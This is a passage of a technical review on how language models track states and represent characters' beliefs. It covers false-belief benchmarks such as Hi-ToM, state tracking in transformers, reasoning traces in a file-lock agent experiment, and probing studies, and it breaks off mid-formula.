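# How language models represent other people's beliefs and intentions when they reason, and how they are trained to do it

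## Puzzle states and social states

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states, such as beliefs, wants and intentions, to others and to predict their behaviour from those states. Developmental psychologists have tested it in children since the early 1980s. Since 2023, computer scientists have given similar tests to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to continue a text by training on enormous collections of text. The results are hard to interpret, partly because a question about someone's mental state usually also tests whether the model can keep track of who was in the room, what moved, and when.

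A state is the set of facts one must know at a given moment to work out what follows. In chess, the state is the position of the pieces, whose turn it is, and a few other facts, such as whether each side may still castle. This state is closed, meaning that the game supplies every variable and known rules change them, so anyone can recompute the position and check it. A social state also includes what people believe, want, feel and intend, and what they believe about each other. *Social World Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes an ordinary world model, which tracks physical surroundings, from a social one, which also tracks each person's beliefs, goals, moral values and emotions.

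Language models have made dramatic progress on problems with closed states, much of it through reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before answering. On a puzzle, the model can use the trace to record the position after each move and read it back before the next. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) ask whether this method, which works so well in mathematics and programming, also helps models reason about other people's mental states, which nobody can observe.

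### The false-belief task

The standard test of theory of mind is a short story. Sally puts a marble into a basket and leaves. Anne takes the marble out and hides it in a box. The child must then say where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. By the age of four, most non-autistic children say the basket, according to The Transmitter's *Theory of mind in autism*. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised the original version in 1983, about a boy called Maxi and his chocolate.

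Tests of this kind are called false-belief tasks because a character has missed a change and so believes something that the listener knows to be untrue. If Sally had watched the marble move, a child who tracked only the marble would still answer correctly, and the experimenter would learn nothing about the child's grasp of belief. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that children in every culture studied go from scoring below chance to scoring above it, typically in the preschool years. The youngest children score below chance because they keep choosing the marble's real location rather than guessing.

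Beliefs can also be nested. "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" is a first-order belief, and "Anne thinks Sally thinks it is in the basket" is a second-order one. The belief order is the number of nested mental states in the sentence. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) gives "I think you believe that she knows" as a third-order example. A question about where the marble really is has order zero.

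### Five people and one pear

*HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extended the false-belief task to five people and fourth-order beliefs. Its benchmark, usually written Hi-ToM, consists of program-generated stories. Five people enter a room where an object lies in a container. One after another, each either moves the object to another container or leaves it alone, then leaves the room. A story has one to three such rounds, mixed with irrelevant sentences, such as one about somebody losing a watch. In half of the stories, people afterwards make deceptive claims, publicly or privately, about where the object is. Each story has five questions, one about the object's real location and one about each order of belief from first to fourth. A fourth-order question is, for instance, where Charlotte thinks Jack thinks Hannah thinks William thinks the carrot is. Each question has 15 answer choices,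 so random guessing is right about 6.7 percent of the time (*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, 2026).

In one of the published stories, Emma, Charlotte, Benjamin, Aiden and Isabella are in a workshop, and a pear is in a red treasure chest. Emma moves the pear to a blue suitcase and leaves. Charlotte leaves, then Benjamin. Aiden moves the pear to a blue crate and leaves. Isabella puts it back in the red treasure chest and leaves.

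One variable, the pear's container, describes the world of this story. Describing the beliefs takes many more. There are five at the first order, one for each person. At the second order, each of the five can have a belief about what any of the other four believes, which makes 20. (This leaves out chains that repeat a name twice in a row, because if people know their own minds, what Emma thinks Emma thinks is just what Emma thinks.) Each further order multiplies the number by four, so order k has 5 × 4^(k−1) chains. Orders one to four have 5, 20, 80 and 320 chains, or 425 in all.

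Filling in these 425 entries takes surprisingly little. He and colleagues attach a list of assumptions to every story: people witness everything until they leave, and everyone knows the order in which the others left. Benjamin last saw the pear in the suitcase, so that is where he thinks it is. Isabella watched him go and knows this. Aiden left before Isabella's move, so he thinks that she thinks the pear is still in the crate. In general an entry depends on whoever in the chain left first, a regularity that also invites shortcuts, rules that give right answers without the ability a test is meant to measure. Before anyone starts making claims, the whole table comes out like this:

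| Order | Belief chains | Blue suitcase | Blue crate | Red treasure chest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 80 | 78 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 320 | 318 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 425 | 417 | 7 | 1 |

Only Isabella's own first-order belief matches reality. The benchmark's rules determine every entry in the table, even when people lie. A listener believes a claim only if the speaker left the room later than the listener did, and speakers do not change their own beliefs by speaking. So when Aiden announces that the pear is in a blue drawer, Emma, Charlotte and Benjamin believe him and Isabella does not. The state is large and describes people's beliefs, but it is still closed, and a program produces the answer key by keeping a dictionary of each person's beliefs at each order.

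Tests with more natural stories often share this property. In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) described three of them, set in households and conversations, using one set of rules with four kinds of thing, seven actions such as "open", "grab" and "tell", and a record of who has seen or heard what. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, translate each story into these terms. An ordinary program then worked out the successive states and gave them back to the model. On the household test MMToM-QA, the model's accuracy rose from 61.4 to 88.3 percent, compared with 82.5 percent for people. Most of its earlier errors on that test therefore came from failing to track the states reliably. *Who Knows What* (2026) cautions that a record of what happened does not establish what each person could know about it. In Hi-ToM, a rule determines that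 too.

### Acting on beliefs and goals

The people in Hi-ToM move pears for no reason, because a random draw in the program decides it. Real people want things, and their wants show in what they do. The standard mathematical description of such a person is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The world is in some state s that the agent cannot see directly. The agent holds a belief b, which assigns a probability to every possible state. After taking an action a and making an observation o, it revises the belief:

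b_new(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

Here T is the probability that the action turns state s into s′, O is the probability of the observation if s′ is now the true state, and ∝ means rescaling the results to add up to 1. The agent then chooses the action with the highest expected reward, where the reward stands for its goal.

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) illustrates this with a game. A prize is behind one of two doors and a tiger is behind the other. The player's payoff is 10 for opening the door with the prize, −100 for opening the door with the tiger, and −1 for listening, which indicates the tiger's side correctly 85 percent of the time. A player who starts at even odds and hears a growl from the left is 85 percent sure that the tiger is there, and about 97 percent sure after a second growl from the left. With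 one move remaining, opening the right-hand door has a higher expected payoff than listening only if the player is more than 90 percent sure that the tiger is on the left. So the player listens again after one growl and opens the right-hand door after two.

Now take the position of somebody watching, who cannot hear the growls. The player opens the right-hand door. Perhaps she is confident that the tiger is on the left. Perhaps she has no idea and does not much mind tigers. Many pairs of belief and goal fit the same action, and the observer has to infer both together. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, write the problem down compactly. If m stands for the agent's mental state, belief and goal included, then

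P(m₀ … m_T | s, a) ∝ P(m₀) × ∏ₜ P(mₜ | mₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁) × P(aₜ | mₜ, sₜ₋₁)

The three factors are how plausible the mental state was at the outset, how it changes with what the agent sees, and how likely someone in that state is to take the observed action. The last factor rises exponentially with the action's expected usefulness, which allows for people who usually, but not always, do what serves their goals.

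The problem gets harder when the observer is also a player. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi replace the set of world states with pairs of a world state and a model of the other agent. That model may contain a belief about the first agent, and so on down. An agent can learn about the other's model, or influence it, only through the shared world. If the nesting never ends, only approximate solutions can be computed. If it stops at level l, with at most M candidate models at each level, the problem requires solving on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs, or about ten thousand for ten candidates and four levels.

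*The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) says that formal accounts generally take the other person's state of knowledge as an input and do not explain how an observer arrives at it. This seems too strong for work like that of Ying and colleagues, who do infer beliefs from actions. But their method weighs only the beliefs and goals that a language model has proposed beforehand, so it cannot consider a motive that was left out.

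### Size, openness and checkability

Calling a problem "social" merges three properties that need not occur together.

Size is the number of things to track, and nesting increases it. In *A Notion of Complexity for Theory of Mind via Discrete World Models*, Huang, La Malfa and colleagues (2024) measure size by counting the events that change the item in question, which may be an apple or somebody's fourth-order belief about the apple. They also count changes to everything else, but with less weight, because a solver must at least notice that those changes are irrelevant.

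Depth of nesting is a poor guide to difficulty, though. *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind* (van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik, 2016) studies belief updating in dynamic epistemic logic, which represents a belief by the set of worlds a person considers possible. It proves that the general problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that no fast method for solving it is known. The problem is already hard for first-order beliefs, so deeper nesting cannot be what makes it hard. It becomes manageable when there are few updates, u, and few alternative events in each, e, because the number of worlds then grows by a factor of at most e^u. In the pear story, only two moves, Aiden's and Isabella's, went unnoticed by at least one person, and each needs two alternatives (it happened, or nothing did). All 425 beliefs can therefore be represented with at most four possible worlds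 and a record of which ones each person considers possible.

Results with language models fit this only loosely. In June 2023 GPT-4 scored close to zero on fourth-order Hi-ToM questions when He and colleagues also required correct answers to all the lower-order questions. A year later *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* reported GPT-4 at or near adult level on a different test, with questions up to the sixth order. The way a test spreads information through the story evidently matters as much as the order of its questions.

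Openness means that nobody has listed the relevant variables. Zhou and colleagues observe that written accounts of social life mention the salient events but tend to leave out mental states and points of view, which the reader has to supply. Yi and colleagues doubt that there is always a fixed list to supply. They imagine an alien, as intelligent as a person, that looks at a Picasso portrait without ever having met a creature with a face. A human viewer sees a face at once and then considers what the painter intended, while the alien sees a much larger number of shapes. The number of states to track therefore depends on what the observer already knows, which undermines any attempt to measure difficulty by counting them. Even an ordinary verb like "hide" may require a reader to track how much a character dreads discovery, which the text never states. Professional norms or local history may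 also decide how a character reacts. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) raises the corresponding question of how people could apply a compact theory of minds to situations in which any fact about the world might turn out to matter.

Checkability is whether an agreed answer exists. Ying and colleagues used films from an earlier experiment. In the films, a student crosses a campus to choose among lunch trucks, some of them out of view, and viewers rate what the student believed and wanted. There is no correct rating, so a model was scored on how well its ratings correlated with the average human ratings. This measure is reasonable, but unlike an answer key, it rewards a model for sharing people's mistakes. Checkability also matters for training, because methods that reward a model whenever a simple rule confirms its answer only work when an agreed answer exists.

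The properties come apart in simple cases. The last row of the table is an invented one.

| Situation | Size | Openness | Checkability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sally and her marble | one first-order belief | closed | one right answer |
| A Hi-ToM story | 425 belief chains per object | closed | one right answer, computed by a program |
| The student and the lunch trucks | one person's beliefs and tastes | nearly closed: the trucks are known | average human rating |
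| Haggling with a buyer who has noted down her top price | two people, little nesting | open: her reasons and tactics could be anything | her note settles the price, though not her reasons |

Of these three properties of social states, skill at closed states is most likely to help with size. A table of nested beliefs like the pear story's is itself a closed state, so a model that tracks a puzzle's state accurately has much of what it needs to fill one in. The skill is less likely to help with openness, because solving problems whose variables are all given offers no practice in working out which variables there are. For the third property, the lack of an agreed answer, researchers first have to decide what would count as the skill carrying over.

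## How models track a closed state

Language models seldom misread a single move in a puzzle, but *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) explains that tracking the puzzle's state is hard because the state after each event depends on every event before it. A model can combine the events in its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads, or in its reasoning trace.

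The activations come from a transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models. It breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and runs each token through a fixed stack of layers. Within a layer, attention copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a small network, the MLP, transforms the result. One run through the stack, called a forward pass, produces one new token. A model that answers without writing a reasoning trace first must therefore compute the state by the top layer.

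### Shuffling objects

Researchers mostly study this with permutation composition, which means working out the order of some objects after a series of rearrangements. Here is a case with three objects and four swaps:

| Step | Positions swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B C |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | B A C |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | B C A |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | C B A |
| 4 | 2 and 3 | C A B |

A person would work down the table one row at a time. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) looked for this method inside small models, mostly Pythia-160M, which has 160 million parameters and 12 layers. They trained the models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. Each model had learned one of two other methods, and they found no sign of the row-by-row one.

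One is an associative scan, which combines neighbouring steps in pairs. Steps 1 and 2 together move the front object to the back, and so do steps 3 and 4. By combining these two results, the model gets from A B C to C A B without working out the orders in between. Each layer doubles the number of steps that a result covers, so 100 steps take seven layers. A model that handled one step per layer would run out of layers after about 12 steps.

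The other method begins with parity. Any given order can be reached from the starting order by an even number of swaps or an odd number, but never both. If three objects start as A B C, an even number of swaps can only produce A B C, B C A or C A B, so the order after four swaps must be one of these. With five objects, parity cuts the 120 possible orders to 60. A model can find the parity of the whole sequence in a few early layers, since it only has to count. It then picks among the remaining orders with something like an associative scan.

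Li and colleagues used a causal intervention to tell the methods apart. They ran a model on a sequence and on a copy with a different first rearrangement, then transplanted activations from the original run into the altered one and checked whether the original answer came back. In deeper layers, they could transplant longer stretches from the beginning of the sequence without any effect, because the relevant information had already moved to later tokens. The length of these stretches grew exponentially with depth, as expected under an associative scan. Li and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that read a fact out of the activations. In some models, a probe could read the parity long before it could read the order, which points to the parity heuristic. They acknowledge that other, unknown methods might leave the same traces.

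Models with the plain associative scan generally handled longer sequences better, and they learned faster. In the other models, parity stayed correct at lengths where the order was already wrong. Their correct parity could easily be mistaken for partial understanding of the whole problem.

Which method a model learns depends partly on chance. Two training runs that differed only in the order of the examples could produce different methods. Li and colleagues could also influence which one a model learned by training it on another task first. Models that first learned to report only the parity went on to use the parity heuristic. This included pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the plain scan. In the three-object version, untrained models always learned the plain scan if they first practised predicting the next item in sequences with artificial "topics", in which certain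 rearrangements tend to occur together. Practice on random sequences made no difference.

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary pretrained models, rather than models trained for one puzzle, on sentences such as "Put the watch into Box 1." and "Remove the jar from Box 2." If CodeLlama-13B kept track of all seven boxes as it read, a probe at the last word before the answer should be able to locate each object mentioned. The probe was right less than 30 percent of the time, compared with about 12 percent for guessing. A probe that only had to decide whether an object was in the box asked about was right nearly 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The model apparently collects information about a box only after the question names it, much as in the lookback mechanism that other researchers have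 described for characters' beliefs.

This method works surprisingly well, but it handles removals poorly. The model tags a removed object in a way that suppresses its name everywhere, instead of recording which box lost it. Tang and colleagues predicted several kinds of error from this and then found them in the model's answers. They suspect that their models differ from those of Li and colleagues because the box stories name each moved object, so searching the text is enough. That search doesn't work for a shuffle that mentions only positions.

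### The limits of fixed depth

Attention passes information only from lower layers to higher ones. If the state after each new word depends on the state before it,

sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ),

where xₜ is the new word, then a transformer that updates word by word must compute each state in a higher layer than the last. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, point out that the state eventually reaches the top of the stack and has nowhere to go.

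Problems can start well before that, because the lower layers can't use what the model concluded in a high layer at an earlier word. In an example from Mozer and colleagues, Fred takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Asked about footwear, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, took this to be a river bank. Asked next whether Fred would find an ATM there, it said this was highly likely. Mozer and colleagues note that newer models make this particular mistake much less often, but they see it as a symptom of the design.

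The number of layers a model needs depends on the problem. Tracking three objects takes a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence is, because their order can be worked out from two running counts, the parity and the number of rotations modulo 3. The order of five objects can't be broken down this way, so the number of layers has to grow with the logarithm of the sequence length, assuming that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. This standard but unproved conjecture implies that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve problems that certain circuits of constant depth cannot. Logarithmic growth is slow. An associative scan over 64,000 steps would need only 16 rounds, which is fewer than the number of layers in many current models.

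But the mathematics shows only that a suitable network exists, and training may not find it. In *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026), a transformer trained on sequences of up to 16 rearrangements of five objects solved sequences of up to six, but was at chance from 12 on, even with eight times the training. Li and colleagues' models handled about 100 rearrangements. The length at which a model fails evidently depends a lot on the model and how it learned.

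It also depends on the kind of update. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts updates into four levels, which are easiest to see in program code:

| Update | Example | What determines the current value |
|---|---|---|
| Set once | let x = 4 | the only assignment |
| Overwrite with a given value | x = 2 | the latest assignment |
| Change relative to the old value | x = x + 5 | every change since the last given value |
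| Swap two variables | x, y = y, x | the history of both variables |

The paper's test, StateBench, has up to 64,000 updates per problem. Four commercial models current in September 2026 (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash) did well on the two easier levels but fell to chance on the two harder ones once problems reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. On the harder levels a mistake affects everything that follows, whereas on the easier ones the next overwrite erases it.

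Hi-ToM, the test with the pear, belongs to the easier half, because every move names the pear's new container. The hard part is working out which moves affect each character's beliefs.

Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) studied how models might learn the hardest level from ordinary text prediction in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*. They turned the shuffling problem into Python sessions in which commands swap variables and print statements reveal part of the result. Qwen3-0.6B, a small transformer from Alibaba, learned to follow single swaps when a print statement came after every command. Its accuracy dropped as the researchers spaced the print statements further apart, up to one every four commands. When each command rearranged the variables arbitrarily, the model failed with any spacing at all.

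A version of DeltaNet, a recurrent network, learned the same task from sparse print statements and also worked on longer sessions than it had seen in training. Recurrent networks pass their state from one token to the next within a layer, so the state does not move up through the layers. In the StateBench study, small recurrent networks also worked at lengths far beyond those in training on the three easier levels, but the transformers did not. The printed value itself helps a transformer because it puts the state back into the text, where the lowest layer can read it.

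### Written states

A reasoning trace does the same job as the print statements, except that the model supplies the values. Once the model has written "B C A", it can start again from its first layer and needs only one more step to compute the next order, however many steps came before. According to the survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a transformer can solve every problem that a finite automaton can if its trace grows in proportion to the input's length. Traces that grow only with the logarithm of that length add little.

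A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the input. A turnstile and the shuffling of five objects are both examples. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model implements such a machine internally when it writes out its states as intermediate steps, which are known as chain-of-thought. They trained a small model similar to GPT-2 to write the state after every step in three problems, each with 60 possible states. In the hardest problem, the states were the 60 orders of five objects that can be reached by an even number of swaps.

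Replacing activations one component at a time showed that the MLPs of the last few layers produced most of the rise in the correct state's score. The last layer alone accounted for 72 percent of it. The 60 states and 60 possible inputs form 3,600 combinations, 60 of which lead to any given state. Zhang and colleagues found groups of neurons that each became active for the combinations leading to one particular state, and they could assign 90 percent of the last layer's neurons to a state this way.

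They then compared the sets of active neurons, N₁ and N₂, for pairs of situations, using their overlap:

|N₁ ∩ N₂| / |N₁ ∪ N₂|

The overlap was close to 1 when two different histories led to the same state and close to 0 when they led to different states, even if the histories looked alike. A good automaton should behave this way, since it keeps only what matters for the future, not how the state came about. This result is stronger evidence of state tracking than correct answers alone, which a model could also produce with a collection of shortcuts.

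The automaton was still brittle. At each step the model relied only on the state it had just written and the next input. When Zhang and colleagues falsified an older state, nothing changed, but when they falsified the latest one, accuracy on the next state fell to 1.7 percent. Training on traces with such errors raised it to 89.6 percent, apparently because the model learned to recover the true previous state from its own earlier activations. No change to the training data fixed the model's failure on longer sequences. A model trained on sequences of up to 20 steps solved 99 percent of those with 20 steps, 24 percent of those with 24 and none of those with 30.

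Larger models can also write a state down and then fail to use it. Mozer and colleagues asked Gemini 3 to think of a number between 1 and 100 and to answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". In its fast mode, the model wrote no number down and said the number was lower than 41, then higher than 70. In its thinking mode, it chose 42 in its trace and correctly answered "lower" to a guess of 60, but it answered "lower" again when they guessed 42.

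### The file-lock experiment

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested whether a written state is useful because the model can look it up later or because writing it forces the model to work it out at that point. The experiment used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, open models from Alibaba with about 8 and 9 billion parameters.

The model acts as an agent that operates a small file system, one command per turn. The system contains three log files and a report, each either locked or unlocked. The agent must move every unlocked log file to an archive, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end. The opening message gives the state of every lock. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips the lock of a random file and announces which file, but not whether it is now locked. The agent can check a lock, but this uses one of its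 eight turns. Otherwise it has to track whether each lock has been flipped an odd or even number of times.

Mouseli and Moayedi varied whether the agent reasoned before each command and how much of its earlier writing stayed in the prompt. The full list of events and commands always stayed, so the agent never lacked the information it needed. The table gives the violation rate, the percentage of attempts to move or delete a log or report file still outside the archive that hit a locked one:

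| Condition | Qwen3-8B, 8 turns | Qwen3.5-9B, 8 turns | Qwen3-8B, 16 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 22.8 | 15.2 | 28.5 |
| Reasoning each turn, earlier reasoning and replies removed | 1.9 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Reasoning each turn, earlier replies kept | 2.3 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| Reasoning each turn, everything kept | 1.4 | 3.4 | 1.7 |

For Qwen3-8B in the eight-turn version, generating reasoning lowered the violation rate by 20.9 percentage points. Retaining the reasoning lowered it by another 0.5 points, which could be chance. The agent completed the whole task in about 75 percent of episodes with reasoning, compared with 44 percent without, so it was not avoiding violations just by doing nothing. Reasoning lowered the violation rate in every Qwen3 model tested, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

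The sixteen-turn version, which has seven flips instead of three, is an exception to the pattern. In that version, keeping all the earlier reasoning lowered the rate by a further 2.8 points (95 percent interval 0.6 to 5.1), although keeping only the replies did not help. Earlier reasoning also helped an agent that did no new reasoning. On 400 saved decisions, Qwen3-8B without current reasoning made 5.25 violations per hundred when it saw only its old commands and 1.25 when it also saw its old reasoning, partly because it then tried to move fewer files.

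#### Stale notes

An agent can make mistakes by relying on notes that were correct when it wrote them but are now out of date. Mouseli and Moayedi collected 75 situations for each model in which the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked and an announced flip then locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 of the 75 situations when its old notes were in the prompt, and in only 10 when they were not.

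They also measured how far the agent's behaviour followed such flips, in both directions, on a scale where 1 means always and 0 means no net response. With its notes in the prompt, Qwen3-8B scored 0.07 without fresh reasoning and 0.33 with it, which is still low. With fresh reasoning, it still moved the newly locked file in 21 of the 75 situations. In all 21, the same file had flipped at least once before, so the agent may have mistaken the new announcement for an old one. In a rerun, labelling every announcement with its place in the sequence halved these errors from 26 to 13.

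Outdated values also cause errors when there are no notes. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, repeatedly changed the value of a variable and then asked for the current one. Of 333 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-7B, 331 were earlier values of the same variable. In a related test with dialogues about people's changing preferences, a probe still gave the current value an average probability of about 85 percent when the model answered with an old one. The current value was present in the model's activations, but the model selected an old one because its attention favoured the older mentions. Redirecting the attention, without retraining, corrected most of these errors when the model was asked directly for the current value.

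Guo and colleagues found failures in much stronger models when the updates depended on one another. In warehouse and software logs with 2,048 operations, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the correct current state in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18. Nine of Opus's failures were answers that hit the length limit. Both models answered all 40 questions correctly when shown a snapshot of the final state, so the difficulty was in reconstructing the state from the log.

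#### Swapping the reasoning

Mouseli and Moayedi also tested whether the agent acts on its reasoning or merely produces it alongside a decision made elsewhere. They built 114 pairs of histories for Qwen3-8B that differed only in whether a certain log file was locked at the start, and the file's lock status never changed afterwards. They let the model reason about each history, then swapped the reasoning within each pair.

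The agent never moved the locked file when it used its own reasoning. When given reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs, about as often as when the file really was unlocked (45). Swapping the histories while keeping the reasoning the same changed the decision in at most two pairs. So the agent acted on the reasoning even when its prompt contained the opposite fact. Qwen3.5-9B behaved the same way.

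In another set of 122 pairs, the lock changed state once before the decision, so the agent had to update its record of whether the file was locked. Qwen3-8B again followed the transplanted reasoning, moving the locked file in 39 pairs, compared with 4 when it used its own reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B did not show the effect here because it rarely moved the file at all after reasoning.

Reasoning helps only partly because it contains the correct state. When Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the statements about the lock, the decision changed in just one pair, so the agent seems to follow the reasoning's conclusion and plan. They also replaced the reasoning with an accurate table of every file's lock and location. On a set of saved decisions, the table reduced Qwen3-8B's violation rate from 49 to 32 percent, while the model's own reasoning reduced it to 6 percent. In the main experiment, the model committed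 112 violations involving log files when it did not reason. In 106 of these, the prompt had last described the file as locked and the lock had not flipped since, so the agent had the relevant fact without needing to track any change, but did not apply it.

The experiment tested only two models, both from one company and small by the standards of late 2026. The events always stayed in the prompt, and an agent that has to discard old events to save space would depend more on its notes. The reasoning agent also had more computation, although filler text of the same length did not produce the benefit.

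### Exact replay

All of these experiments rely on a program that can replay the events and report the true state after each one. Mouseli and Moayedi used one to decide whether each command was safe, and Guo and colleagues used one to check answers about their long logs. With a replay, an experimenter can find the step where a trace goes wrong, plant an error, or construct two histories that differ in one lock.

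The replay works only if every event is visible. Siems and colleagues give the example of a program that swaps two variables only if a random number is below 0.5. Someone reading the code cannot know whether the swap took place and can only assign a probability of one half to each order. If the program then prints one of the variables, the uncertainty disappears. This is the same kind of belief revision as in the game with the tiger. Siems and colleagues argue that much real code requires it, because programs depend on things the text does not show, such as random choices and outside services.

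When every event is visible, replaying the events also produces training data. Zhang and colleagues could teach their model to recover from a false entry because they knew the correct one. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) went further and trained a model on the exact state at each point in the input. The model writes a short thought after every few tokens, compresses it, and adds it to the activations of the next few tokens in an early layer. During training, the correct thoughts replace the model's own. Because these are all available in advance, the model can learn from the whole sequence at once.

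They compared this with ordinary written reasoning in Qwen2.5-0.5B, using problems about a coin that people flip repeatedly. Both versions learned to answer perfectly for up to 10 flips. On sequences of 10 to 100 flips, the version trained on exact states was right 98 percent of the time, while the version with ordinary written reasoning was right 12 percent of the time. A harder task, with several integer variables that affect one another, needed longer training examples. After training on up to 10 operations, the new method reached only 34 percent on the longer problems. After training on up to 40, it reached 98 percent, compared with 88 percent for ordinary written reasoning.

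## How models represent other people's beliefs internally

Researchers study how a model represents a belief like Sally's by using probes and causal interventions on its activations. The two methods test different things, and their results are not always consistent.

### What a probe can show

A successful probe shows that the activations contain a piece of information, but not that the model uses it. In the dialogues about changing preferences, for instance, a probe could still find the current preference when the model answered with an old one.

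The information may also be easy to find simply because the input gives it away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore compares a probe's score with two others. The floor is what a classifier achieves from simple features of the input, and the ceiling is the best score that the whole input allows:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

One of Garg's examples is a model trained on moves in Othello, a board game in which a new disc can flip the opponent's discs to the other colour. A classifier based on who had placed each disc, ignoring all flips, described 80 percent of the squares correctly. A linear probe for black, white and empty squares scored only 74 percent, so its score isn't evidence that the model tracks the flips. But a linear probe scored 99 percent, against a baseline of 81, when the squares were labelled "mine" and "theirs" instead, so the first probe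 had tested for the wrong variable.

### The reader's view and the character's

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) was an early search for representations of belief in two small open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or misses it. The story is followed by a statement about which milk is in the pitcher. One probe classified whether the statement was true from the viewpoint of an all-knowing reader, and another classified whether Noor would believe it. Each story was written both with the character seeing the change and with the character missing it, and each version was paired with both statements, so no single phrase revealed the character's belief.

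Zhu and colleagues trained probes on every attention head. Each layer has several of these units, which copy information between tokens. In Mistral, probes on many heads could identify the reader's view. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at identifying Noor's view, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80 percent accurate.

They then altered the activations of the most informative heads while the model answered questions about what characters believed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the character saw the change (true belief) and when she missed it (false belief), and the percentage of stories for which the model got both versions right:

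| Direction added | Mistral: true | false | both | DeepSeek: true | false | both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| "The character believes it" | 96 | 30 | 29 | 73 | 50 | 42 |
| "It is not true" | 84 | 49 | 41 | 65 | 46 | 44 |
| "The character believes it, but it is not true" | 85 | 66 | 58 | 63 | 74 | 38 |

The third row shows the difference between a model containing information and using it. A probe could read the character's belief from these heads, but pushing the activations in the probe's direction had almost no effect. The combined direction in the last row clearly helped Mistral. In DeepSeek, it raised the false-belief score but lowered the true-belief score, and the "both" score barely changed. That looks more like a shift towards one kind of answer than an improvement in tracking who knows what.

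The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes later work by Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues, which found that a model's representation of other people's beliefs shifts even with prompt changes that should not matter, while its representation of the reader's view stays fairly stable. The representation of other people's beliefs was more reliable in larger models and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests.

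### Bob, Carla and the drinks

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) worked out how a model infers a character's belief from a story. They mainly studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 80 layers, and repeated the experiments on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

The stories have two characters, two containers and two drinks. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The prompt states that characters only have beliefs about what they do or can observe, and that the model should answer "unknown" if a character has no belief about a container. Llama-3-70B answered correctly about 95 percent of the time when the story didn't include who could see whom, and 92 percent when it did.

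Suppose the question is what Bob believes the bottle contains. The model finds the answer in four steps:

1. **Numbering.** It gives every character, container and drink an ordering ID, a pattern in the activations that marks the item as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are all first. Carla, the cup and the coffee are all second.
2. **Binding.** It copies the IDs of Bob and the bottle to the word "beer", where they sit next to the beer's own ID.
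3. **Binding lookback.** Once the question has named Bob and the bottle, copies of their IDs move to the last token of the prompt. Attention compares them with the IDs stored at each drink, finds the match at "beer", and brings back that drink's ID, which means "first drink".
4. **Answer lookback.** Attention uses this ID to find the first drink in the story and brings back the word "beer".

Both lookbacks rely on the ordinary arithmetic of attention. The weight that a later token t gives to an earlier token s is proportional to

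exp(qₜ · kₛ / √d),

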